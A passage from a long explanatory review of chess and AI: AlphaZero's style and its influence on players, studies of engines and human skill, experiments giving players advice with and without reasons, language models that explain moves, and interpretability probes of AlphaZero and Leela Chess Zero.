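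AlphaZero often advanced its rook's pawn, the one at the edge of the board, to the sixth rank, beside the pawns sheltering the opponent's king. This was one of the two habits that struck players most. Players had usually saved this advance for a direct attack, because a pawn that far forward is hard to defend, but AlphaZero kept the pawn there for the rest of the game. The pawn takes escape squares away from the king, so the opponent has to worry about checkmate along the back row even after most of the pieces are gone, and the king is slow to join an endgame.

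AlphaZero also gave up pawns, and sometimes more, with no quick way to win them back. In return it got more active pieces or shut an enemy piece out of play, and it exploited these advantages over the next twenty or thirty moves. Older engines, whose evaluation started with a count of material, tended to reject such sacrifices unless the search found a concrete gain.

The ideas in AlphaZero's games were familiar to chess players. Masters had sacrificed material for lasting activity long before computers, and some had been fond of pushing the rook's pawn. AlphaGo's Move 37 broke a rule that Go teachers taught, but chess players mostly learned from AlphaZero's games that ideas they had regarded as risky were sounder than they had thought. They probably took to its style so readily because they could already explain its moves and now had a reason to trust them.

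Carlsen is the best-documented case. In June 2019 he called AlphaZero his "hero" and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Bilalić and colleagues write that from 2018 on he preferred activity to material and made long-term sacrifices that elite players usually avoid because the outcome is uncertain. He went unbeaten in 125 games from July 2018 to October 2020, winning 42 and drawing 83.

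It is harder to say whether AlphaZero made him better. Bilalić and colleagues compared his moves with Stockfish's and found that his play in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career, but not quite as accurate as around 2012 and 2013. AlphaZero may still have helped him, because a sacrifice that an engine rates slightly lower can be an excellent choice against a person who has to defend for three hours. But that leaves only his own account and the style of his games as evidence of AlphaZero's influence, and he was also using ordinary engines.

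Researchers could test whether the profession as a whole changed its style by counting, in master games before and after December 2017, how often a rook's pawn reaches the sixth rank by move 25 and how often a player stays a pawn down for ten moves without a forced return. Bilalić and colleagues measure accuracy, which can't answer this question. A rise in these counts in the 2020s could come from AlphaZero, from Leela Chess Zero, which had spread a similar style by 2018, or from Stockfish, which added a neural network in 2020.

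### Western players and the first chess computers

Two studies have used large numbers of games to test whether machines made chess players better. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) examines the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, small dedicated machines that people played against at home. These went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but hardly reached the Soviet Union before 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics.

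Gaessler and Piezunka followed 19,285 tournament players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000. They compared each player's performance over time, adjusting for age and calendar year. Performance in the two regions followed similar trends before 1977. Western players pulled ahead while only they could buy the machines, and the gap closed after 1989. On average, access raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, enough to increase the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent.

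The figure is an average over everyone in the region, whether or not they owned a machine. A 1987 survey estimated that about one in six West German chess players owned one. The share was probably higher among tournament players, but if half of them trained with a computer and the others gained nothing, the users gained an average of about 22 points.

Ratings may also understate the gain, because they only measure players against one another. If all Western players improve together, games among themselves don't change their average rating. In the 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, several times what an 11-point rating difference predicts.

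The evidence on the moves themselves is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost. Players with access to a chess computer lost 0.36 hundredths of a pawn less per move, with a standard error of 0.30, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Early machines always opened the same way when they had White, so owners mostly took White themselves and should have improved more with it. They did (0.71, against 0.38 with Black), but that difference is not statistically significant either.

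Only players weaker than the best chess machine on sale gained much from access, so strong players did not benefit much until machines reached their level. Players in countries with few chess events gained more than those in countries with many, as one would expect if the machines were replacing human opponents.

The end of the Cold War changed the supply of electronics, but it also let Soviet players travel more freely to Western tournaments after 1989, which could also have closed the gap. Easier travel can't explain why the gap opened in 1977, or why a player's gain depended on whether they were weaker than that year's best machine, so chess computers are still the most likely cause of much of the gap.

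Gaessler and Piezunka also found a drawback to having access to chess computers. They defined a blunder as a move in the worst tenth by evaluation lost. When an opponent blundered, a player without access became 32 percentage points more likely to win, and one with access became about 30 points more likely. Their explanation is that computers don't get tired and so rarely make human mistakes, which gives players who use them less practice at punishing such mistakes.

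The loss is small. Players with access still won more often than players without it, by about five points in games where the opponent blundered and nearly eight in games with no blunder. The explanation also fits the earliest machines a little less well, because they played like amateurs and made many mistakes. Those mistakes differed from people's, which may be enough to support the explanation, but the data don't show which mistakes the players had learned to exploit.

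### Elite players since 1985

For each year from 1985 to 2021, Bilalić and colleagues studied the twenty highest-rated players in the world, the twenty best under 20 and the twenty best over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves, half of them by these players' opponents. They left out each game's first ten moves, which players at this level know by heart, and everything after move 60.

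The main measure of a player's moves is accuracy, a percentage based on how much each move lowers the player's winning chance. On the Lichess curve, a move that takes a player from an even position to two pawns down lowers that chance by 17.6 percentage points, while a move that takes a player from ten pawns ahead to eight lowers it by 2.5. By a simple count of lost pawns, the two moves would be equally bad.

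The researchers expected the top players and the juniors to improve most, with jumps when home computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s and again when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier conference abstract based on 2.8 million moves, had reported gains at both points. The full data show something less tidy:

| Group | When accuracy improved |
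|---|---|
| Top 20 in the world | Gradually, from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s; no sudden jump |
| Top 20 under 20 | A jump around 1999, then a slower rise |
| Top 20 over 65 | A jump in the mid-2010s |

The accuracy of the top players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine on sale, but two quantities that both mostly rise over 37 years will correlate whatever the reason. The sudden improvement among juniors in about 1999 is better evidence. It came when young players got cheap computers, strong programs and millions of games online. The effects of these can't be separated, and a junior who finds good opponents on the internet will improve without any engine.

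The seniors' jump may have happened because the group's members change every year. There were few games by players over 65, so one or two former world-class players reaching that age could raise the average noticeably. The top players and juniors declined a little in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most tournaments.

Neural-network engines made no visible difference to the best chess players, at least up to 2021, whereas Go professionals' grades began to climb soon after the first strong engines appeared. The likeliest reason is that chess engines improved slowly. They were at amateur level in 1977 and overtook the best humans between about 2002 and 2006, so players had been learning from their corrections for decades before AlphaZero. Go professionals went from having no useful engine to having a superhuman one in about two years. If so, the smooth curve in chess reflects learning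 spread over a longer time and is not evidence that chess players learned less from engines.

Some of the rise in accuracy must also come from memorized moves. If masters prepare 10 to 20 moves, as TechSpot reports, up to ten prepared moves per game remain after Bilalić and colleagues remove the first ten. In a 40-move game, that could be a third of the moves they graded. The Go studies have the same problem. In chess, unlike Go, researchers could reduce it considerably by grading only the moves played after a game reaches a position not found in any earlier game.

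### Dependence on preparation

Players have complained about memorised openings since before engines were strong. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a version of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, giving 960 possible starting positions, too many for anyone to prepare in depth. Carlsen has since helped to launch a series of elite tournaments with the same rules. Part of the complaint is about boredom, and TechSpot notes that draws have become more common among top players, who follow the same engine-approved lines to the same equal positions.

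A player who gets a good position from her file without working out why it is good may also be less able to play it than someone who reached it by thinking. Gaessler and Piezunka raise a similar worry about training in general, that people will learn less from a machine when they can't figure out why it responds as it does.

Many professionals would reply that preparation only has to win games. Timman didn't need to understand every position with two bishops against a knight, and a player who reaches move 18 with an extra half-hour on the clock has gained something whether or not she could explain each move. Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, grew up in the Soviet Union without strong programs or large databases. He has described them as advantages that younger players have and he lacked, but said he was not complaining.

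The reply is right about any single game. It is less convincing over a career, since opponents have the same engines, and memorising an equal line gives no advantage against someone who has memorised it too. The game is then decided after both players' preparation runs out, when the player who understands the position has the advantage. This depends on the ban on engines during play. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments and in tournaments that allowed engines, and found that using AI made the players' traditional skills obsolete.

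## Experiments that give chess players advice with and without reasons

Tournament records show which engine moves players adopted, but every player received the moves without reasons, so the records can't show whether a player who rejected a move would have accepted it with an explanation. An experimenter can test this by giving one group a move and another group the same move with a reason. The reason may lead players to follow the advice more often, play better while they have it, or play better later without it. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and few experiments measure more than one or two.

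### The same move with and without a reason

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, ran the most direct comparison. They recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and checked that each knew the rules of chess. They then removed eight who had missed a day or had won every game and so were probably experts. The remaining 60 belonged to four groups, assigned at random:

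- One group practised without help.
- One group saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board.
- One group saw the highlighted move and a sentence giving a reason, which a program drew from Stockfish's evaluation.
- One group saw the same, but the program could also mention that a move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate.

The program put the readable terms of Stockfish's older evaluation on a common scale, picked the ones with the most weight, and inserted them into prepared sentences. Das and Chernova added captures, checks and checkmates by hand because the evaluation had no term for checkmate.

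Each player faced Stockfish in nine endgames a day for three consecutive days, and each endgame could be won in fewer than five moves. Players had no help in the first three and last three games of each day, and only these games counted. They saw about 18 suggested moves a day.

Players who saw only highlighted moves did no better in their unaided games than those who had practised alone. Players who also got reasons based on Stockfish's terms were not significantly better than either group. Only the group given the added facts about captures and checkmates won significantly more games than both the players who had practised alone and those who had seen only highlighted moves. Its individual moves were better than those of the players who had practised alone, but not significantly better than those of the players who had seen only highlighted moves.

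With about 15 players in a group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Two groups of that size must differ by about one standard deviation, a large effect, for a standard test to detect the difference four times out of five. So the result is weak evidence that bare moves teach nothing. The two groups given reasons also did not differ significantly in their results, so the researchers could not show that the added facts were what mattered.

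The successful explanations may also have taught players something simpler than why the engine preferred a move. Every test position contained a quick win, so a beginner who had learned to look for checkmate would do better in all of them, though a master already does this. The program could also warn players who proposed one of the worst third of available moves, so players given reasons may have learned about bad moves too.

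On the first day, the groups' results did not differ significantly, but players given the fullest reasons agreed more strongly that they had improved than players given only moves or no help. Reasons can make players feel they have learned something before there is any measurable sign of it.

### Whether players follow the advice

Das and Chernova graded only the unaided games, so their results don't show how often players followed the highlighted moves. To measure that, researchers need to know what a player would have done alone. In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues had 100 participants choose their own move in each of 30 chess puzzles before seeing the advice. The researchers also tracked participants' confidence in the program and in themselves.

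The advice was often wrong. For some participants, the program was right 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20 per cent of the time in the last ten. For the others, it was right 20 per cent of the time in the first 20 and 80 per cent in the last ten. Someone who accepted all the advice would solve about 18 puzzles in the first case and 12 in the second. Someone who could solve half the puzzles alone, and who accepted advice only while it was reliable, would solve about 21 in the first case and 18 in the second. Following more advice is therefore not always better, and players have to notice when the program is unreliable. A chess professional using Stockfish faces a different problem, because Stockfish is almost always right.

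Players can also reject too much advice, as *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) found. People at chess tournaments evaluated positions from past games, then could revise their answers after advice from a stronger or a weaker player. The weaker participants lost more than the stronger ones by keeping their first answer when the advice was good, so the advice did not close the gap between the two groups. The advisers were people, so distrust of machines cannot explain the reluctance. Players might follow an engine more readily, since they don't doubt that it is stronger.

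In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) examine separately how a user's expertise affects her trust in a program that explains itself and how that trust affects what she does. A strong player may reject an engine's advice because she doesn't trust the engine, or because she trusts it but thinks her own move is about as good. An explanation of the engine's move would address the first reason directly, but it would help with the second only if it showed her what was wrong with her own move.

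### Playing better with the advice on the screen

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tested written advice on 30 university students. Twenty-five had Chess.com ratings, none above 2000. Each student solved 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics, ten without help, ten with the book's own solution, and ten with a description by OpenAI's language model o3. The researchers gave o3 the best moves according to Stockfish, with answers to up to three replies by the opponent. They rotated the puzzles so that each one appeared under all three conditions.

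The score is a winning chance from 0 to 1, calculated by applying the Lichess formula to Stockfish's evaluation at the end of the puzzle. Students had to respond to up to three different replies by the opponent, and the score came from the one they handled worst. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

| Players | No help | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
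| Rated up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |

Both kinds of text helped players in every band. The book's solutions closed about a third of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and o3's descriptions closed a little over a quarter. The strongest band gained least, but it also had the least room to improve. With about eight players in each band and scores that varied by about 0.1 within each, the differences between bands could be due to chance.

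When the researchers scored only the opponent's best reply, the order reversed, and students did better with o3's descriptions (0.604) than with the book's solutions (0.573). They scored 0.452 without help. The book's solutions are short. In one, White can give up the queen on d5 because a knight fork then wins it back with an extra piece. For the same puzzle, o3 listed three possible replies with an answer to each, but called the black knight on d5 a pawn.

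These results don't show that reasons helped, because both texts also named the moves. A student could have scored better by playing the named move and ignoring the rest. A group that received only the moves would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't include one.

Cui and colleagues ran that comparison with language models as the players. On 100 puzzles from Lichess, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.851 with a bare list of Stockfish's moves and replies, and 0.813 with a written description of the same list. With a list of the chess ideas in the puzzle, such as a fork or an exposed king, it scored 0.611, no better than without help. So the moves raised o3's score, and describing them in words did not raise it further. People may respond differently. In the same study, students gained more on the stricter score from the book's solutions, while o3 gained more from its own text.

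People also failed to use all the information in the descriptions. When given o3's descriptions and scored only on finding the best reply, o3 played perfectly, while the students closed just over half of the gap to perfect play. The descriptions contained enough to solve the puzzles, so the students must have misread some of the text, doubted it, or chosen their own moves instead.

A player who accepts a good move may still be worse off if she can't handle the position that follows. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, starts from this problem, which also made the quiet move in the Marshall Attack attractive. An adviser who wants her to win may do better to recommend an easier move. Explaining the harder move would help her only if the explanation also taught her how to continue.

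Advice can also stop short of naming a move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues distinguish "attention signals", which alert someone that a decision matters, from "action signals", which tell them what to do. Their article in INSEAD Knowledge suggests that alerts work only if the person has the time and energy to think, and that a direct recommendation may be better under pressure if it is reliable. Yang, in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, studied a format between the two, in which one partner names the piece to move and the other chooses where it goes. The second partner has to work out why that piece was chosen to find the move.

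### Playing better later, without the advice

In 2025, Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reported a twelve-week trial in chess clubs. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, writes that there were 216 participants, all with at least a year of training and about half of them 18 or younger. They trained on an app against an engine set to their level.

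According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the app alerted every student when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that the move was best or showed the best move with an explanation. Students in one of the two conditions also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

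Students without a button for requesting moves improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by 30 per cent. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference persisted in tests weeks after the training ended. Students with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for a move every three or four turns. Strong players over-relied on it too. Students who were learning chess because they enjoyed it lost less than the others.

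The students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would reduce a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, so playing fewer games would explain less than half of the difference. The rest probably comes from what the students did during the games. Most of the loss came from positions that students could have solved with effort, where the button replaced the work they would have learned from.

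Both groups received explanations, so the trial doesn't compare advice with and without reasons. It does show that attaching a reason to a move is not enough to make the advice a good lesson. Every student saw an explanation after trying to find the move, but those with the button could also see one before trying. Go professionals who analyse their finished games with KataGo get help only after trying, like the students without the button. The online Go students who kept an engine running on a second screen could get help before trying, as the students with the button could, and they too believed that they were improving.

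The chess students were aware that relying on tips could hurt their learning. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Poulidis and his co-authors asked students with the button which kind of training they would prefer in future, and 40 per cent chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. The researchers say in INSEAD Knowledge that they had expected some harm from heavy use, but not so much from such a small change in the app.

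The two groups together learned more than club members who didn't take part. That comparison is weaker than the one between the groups, because people who accept an invitation to train for twelve weeks are probably keener than those who don't. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert used records of 52,000 online players and found that engine feedback on failures improved later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. This fits the importance of trying first.

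### Language models that write the reasons

Das and Chernova's method needs an engine whose evaluation consists of readable terms, which neural networks lack. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in a 2026 interview that players can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". Researchers are now trying to generate explanations with language models. Cui and colleagues gave a language model the engine's moves and asked it to describe them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to the inside of Leela Chess Zero's network.

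They first trained the connection by asking the combined model, which they call QUEEN, simple questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square after a given move. Then they showed it explanations of chess positions by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model. QUEEN then improved over seven rounds. In each round, it named three promising moves in a position and explained the position after each move. Another language model merged the three texts into a new explanation of the original position. The researchers checked the new lines of play with Stockfish, discarded those that had become worse, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

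Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating on the Lichess scale rose from 1782 to 2697. The median grandmaster on that scale is rated 2730 in blitz (fast chess). GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071. These estimates are rough because they come from 32 games per model, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance.

QUEEN's reasons are less reliable than its moves. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, 97.1 per cent of its recommended moves were free of serious mistakes, defined as moves that lower a player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Only 66.6 per cent of its supporting lines of play were free of them. In about a third of positions, then, a player who followed the line to see why the move was good would come to a serious mistake by one side or the other.

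Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, below three general-purpose language models that play much worse chess. The researchers think invented motifs survive the merging step and enter the next round of training. The highest score, 3.61, went to GPT-5.6-Sol, which graded its own work. Cui and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt such grades, because their language model gained most from machine-written text while the students gained most from a book.

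QUEEN explains its own move, which may not be the engine's. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8 per cent. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN does not merely copy Leela's move and invent a reason for it. But a player who wants to know why Leela prefers its move would often get an argument for a different one.

Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Body Alignment*, compared reasons given by grandmasters, by commentators who interpret an engine's output, and by language models. Reranking a model's candidate answers brought its reasons closer to human ones but reduced tactical strength somewhat, so the most natural explanation may belong to a slightly worse move.

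### How few masters took part

Das and Chernova excluded anyone who seemed to be an expert. The strongest students in Cui and colleagues' study were rated at most 2000 on Chess.com, well below master level, and the players in the club trial were students with coaches. Bouacida and colleagues recruited at tournaments, so their subjects probably included some stronger players, but the advice came from people. The main evidence on grandmasters is DeepMind's small study, which used concepts from AlphaZero.

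The amateurs' results may not apply to masters, because a reason can help a player in two ways. It gives her evidence that the move is good, and it can teach her something she can use elsewhere. The evidence matters little if she already trusts the engine. If she is 99 per cent sure that its move is at least as good as hers, even a perfect explanation can raise her confidence by only one percentage point, compared with forty if she is 60 per cent sure.

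None of the experiments with amateurs varied what the players believed about the adviser. The students in the club trial knew that the button gave the best move, which is close to knowing that the adviser is superhuman. Cui and colleagues' students saw the book's solutions and o3's descriptions in the same place under the board. Chong and colleagues' program was wrong too often for anyone to treat it as superhuman. To test whether missing reasons stop experts from following a superhuman engine, an experiment would need masters who know which engine is advising them and who commit to their own move before they see its choice.

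Such a trial would be hard to run with separate groups. Researchers would need about 64 players in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Bhaskar and colleagues count 1,899 grandmasters, so a trial with grandmasters alone would need about one in fifteen of them. Researchers could use far fewer players if each received some moves with reasons and others without, just as each student in Cui and colleagues' study received all three kinds of help.

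## Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from a person or program that looked at a move after the engine had chosen it, so they may have had little to do with the engine's actual reasons. Researchers could avoid this problem by finding those reasons inside the network, but only if the network uses concepts that chess players would recognise. AlphaZero might not, because it trained entirely on games against itself.

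In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside the program. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

### How a probe works

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. After the last layer, the network produces a prior for each move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks for these. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search, so the move preferences they report are priors, and with search AlphaZero could still choose a different move.

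A probe is a simple model that tries to read a known concept off the activations. The researchers built theirs in five steps:

1. They defined each concept as a rule that gives every position a number. For the bishop pair, the number is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 if not. Concepts such as mobility and king safety came from the readable evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, the 2016 version. The researchers wrote 116 more rules themselves.
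2. They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, removed duplicate positions and applied the rules to the rest.
3. They fed the positions to AlphaZero and recorded the activations at every layer. They did this for copies of the network saved at many points during training.
4. For each concept, layer and copy, they fitted a separate probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions.
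5. They scored the probe on 30,000 positions that they had kept back.

Fitting a probe means finding the weights **w** that satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; L\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(z_d),\, c(z_0)\big) + \lambda |\mathbf{w}|$$

z₀ is the position, c(z₀) is the concept's true value and z_d is the activations after layer d. The probe g multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. L is the squared difference between the probe's output and the true value. The last term penalises large weights, which pushes the unhelpful ones to zero, so the probe uses only some of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its sum into a probability.

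As an invented example, suppose that a layer has only three activations, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and that the concept is material, meaning how many pawns' worth of pieces White is ahead. Fitting gives the probe 2a₁ + 0a₂ − a₃. The researchers then try it on four positions they had kept back:

| Position | a₁, a₂, a₃ | Probe's answer | True material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| B | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
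| C | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.9 | −1 |
| D | 0.1, 0.7, 1.7 | −1.5 | −2 |

The score is r², which equals one minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total from always guessing the average. The probe's squared errors total 0.30 and those from guessing the average total 14, so r² is 1 − 0.30/14, or about 0.98. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of right answers, rescaled so that 50 per cent correct counts as zero.

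A high probe score alone would not show that AlphaZero had learned anything. Material, for example, is a weighted sum of the pieces, so a probe could compute it almost directly from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw position and to the untrained network, and looked for improvement over both. As a further check, they gave the probes random labels, and every probe scored zero.

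*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, uses a different control. The researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and fitted a second probe to the network's activations for the scrambled boards. They then subtracted the second probe's accuracy from the first's. If a probe does equally well on scrambled boards, it has learned the labels without relying on what the network had learned about Hex.

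### What the probes found

Probes could read many human concepts from the trained network with high, though not perfect, accuracy. For most of these concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from layer to layer and levelled off at about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by that layer, and that the later layers select a move or compute something outside their list of concepts.

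One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for this concept kept rising through the later layers. Since a mate threat depends on a move not yet played, the researchers take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search.

Other concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. Probes predicted Stockfish's threats score more and more accurately during training, then less accurately. Past 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score also became less predictable from the later layers. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers's Chess.com report on the study, describes AlphaZero as following Stockfish's view of material for a time and then turning away from it. That is one possible reading, but the later layers may instead drop a number they no longer need, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

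The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score suggest another reason a probe can be inaccurate. In twelve of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying the function. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. If this explanation is right, the probe's prediction differed from Stockfish's score because AlphaZero's activations held a better assessment of the position.

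### The order in which AlphaZero learned

A probe starts from the activations and predicts a concept. McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction, using concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here **c** is a list of concept values for the position, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result on the engine's scale of −1 to +1. A large weight means that the concept helps to predict the evaluation. With only piece counts in the list, the weights came close to the values that beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight, after about 128,000 steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, the weights changed during training in an order that a chess teacher would find familiar:

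| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to do so |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Material takes on most of its importance |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight |

Kramnik had not seen these results when the researchers gave him games between four versions of AlphaZero, saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. Each version played 100 games against the next. The 32,000-step version won all 100 against the earliest one. Kramnik thought the earliest version misjudged what pieces were worth in complicated positions and lost material in exchanges. He thought the 32,000-step version evaluated material well but underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices.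 It lost to the 64,000-step version by 79 games to one, with 20 draws. He thought the last version was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

His account agrees with the measurements, but this is only modest support because any strong player would expect a learner to grasp material before king safety. Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. The researchers tested this with games from sharp and quiet openings, but Doggers reports that they considered the results only circumstantial.

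### Two histories of the opening

The researchers then compared AlphaZero's first moves with five centuries of recorded human games. They measured variety by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each first move. A player who chose equally among White's 20 legal first moves would have an entropy of 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common moves.

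| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's prior | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.86 bits (about 7) |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits (about 1.3), years 1400–1800 | 1.87 bits (about 3.7), end of the 20th century |

AlphaZero began by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice, while people began almost entirely with 1.e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, and gradually added others. Some of this contrast comes from the data, because the human figures describe games between fairly expert players who learned from each other, while AlphaZero's include the period when it chose moves at random. The researchers warn against reading much into AlphaZero's final first-move preferences, because its training games were quick and included random moves to encourage exploration.

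Their best example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a knight and a bishop after both sides have advanced their king's pawns. Black can attack the bishop with a pawn on a6 or bring a knight to f6, the Berlin defence. Players long regarded the Berlin as slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 championship match against Kasparov. Many now consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the priors:

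| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

The split supports the human view that neither move is clearly better. One run gave its preferred move a prior of 89 per cent, yet another run of the same program preferred the other move. When an engine strongly prefers one of two good moves, there may therefore be no chess reason for a player to find.

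Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers that he had wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. DeepMind could explore a version of this question by retraining AlphaZero. The four runs were similar in some respects and different in others, so AlphaZero, at least, can become strong in more than one way.

### What a successful probe proves

When a probe succeeds, it shows that a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover a concept, but not that the network uses the concept to choose a move. For example, a probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which adjusts for the mixture of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers. But the term had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, and a probe could no longer read it from the last layer. McGrath and colleagues state that concept methods like theirs show correlation,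 not causation.

The regression on AlphaZero's evaluation comes closer to testing whether the network uses a concept, but it has the same weakness. If the network relied instead on some quantity of its own that usually rises with king safety, the regression would still give king safety a large weight.

Also, a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. The researchers tried to get around this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into a few recurring patterns without labels. Some patterns made sense to people, but most in the later layers remained unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to see meaning in some patterns that people can make little sense of, and he suspected that people might be missing something important. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for concepts that human players lack.

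Go has fewer ready-made definitions of concepts than chess because players' terms for good and bad shape are hard to turn into rules. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) collected 10,000 games with written comments and used words from the comments as labels for probes on two Go networks. Commentators mention only what they find worth mentioning, so these probes partly predict what a person would say about a position. They can't show whether the network used a concept to choose its move.

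The concepts found in a network may not carry over to new positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes a 270-million-parameter network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, Fischer's version with shuffled starting positions. King safety and mobility matter in both games, so high scores on positions from ordinary games would not show that a network could apply these concepts elsewhere.

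### Changing the activations to see what matters

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of information by altering that information inside the network and seeing whether its move changes. They did this with Leela Chess Zero because DeepMind never released AlphaZero's network. The version they used has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters (Cruz, 2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

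In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) took puzzles that Leela solves without search and made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the solution. They then reran the original position with the activations for one square replaced by those from the altered position. If the right move became much less likely, the information on that square had mattered. Replacing the activations had an outsized effect on the square where the player would move a piece on the next turn of the solution. So Leela's network uses information about future moves, which a probe alone could not have established.

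That experiment tested look-ahead, not a strategic concept such as king safety. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied something closer to the concepts in the AlphaZero study. They converted the activations after each layer into a move, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output gave a different one. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles that Leela solved.

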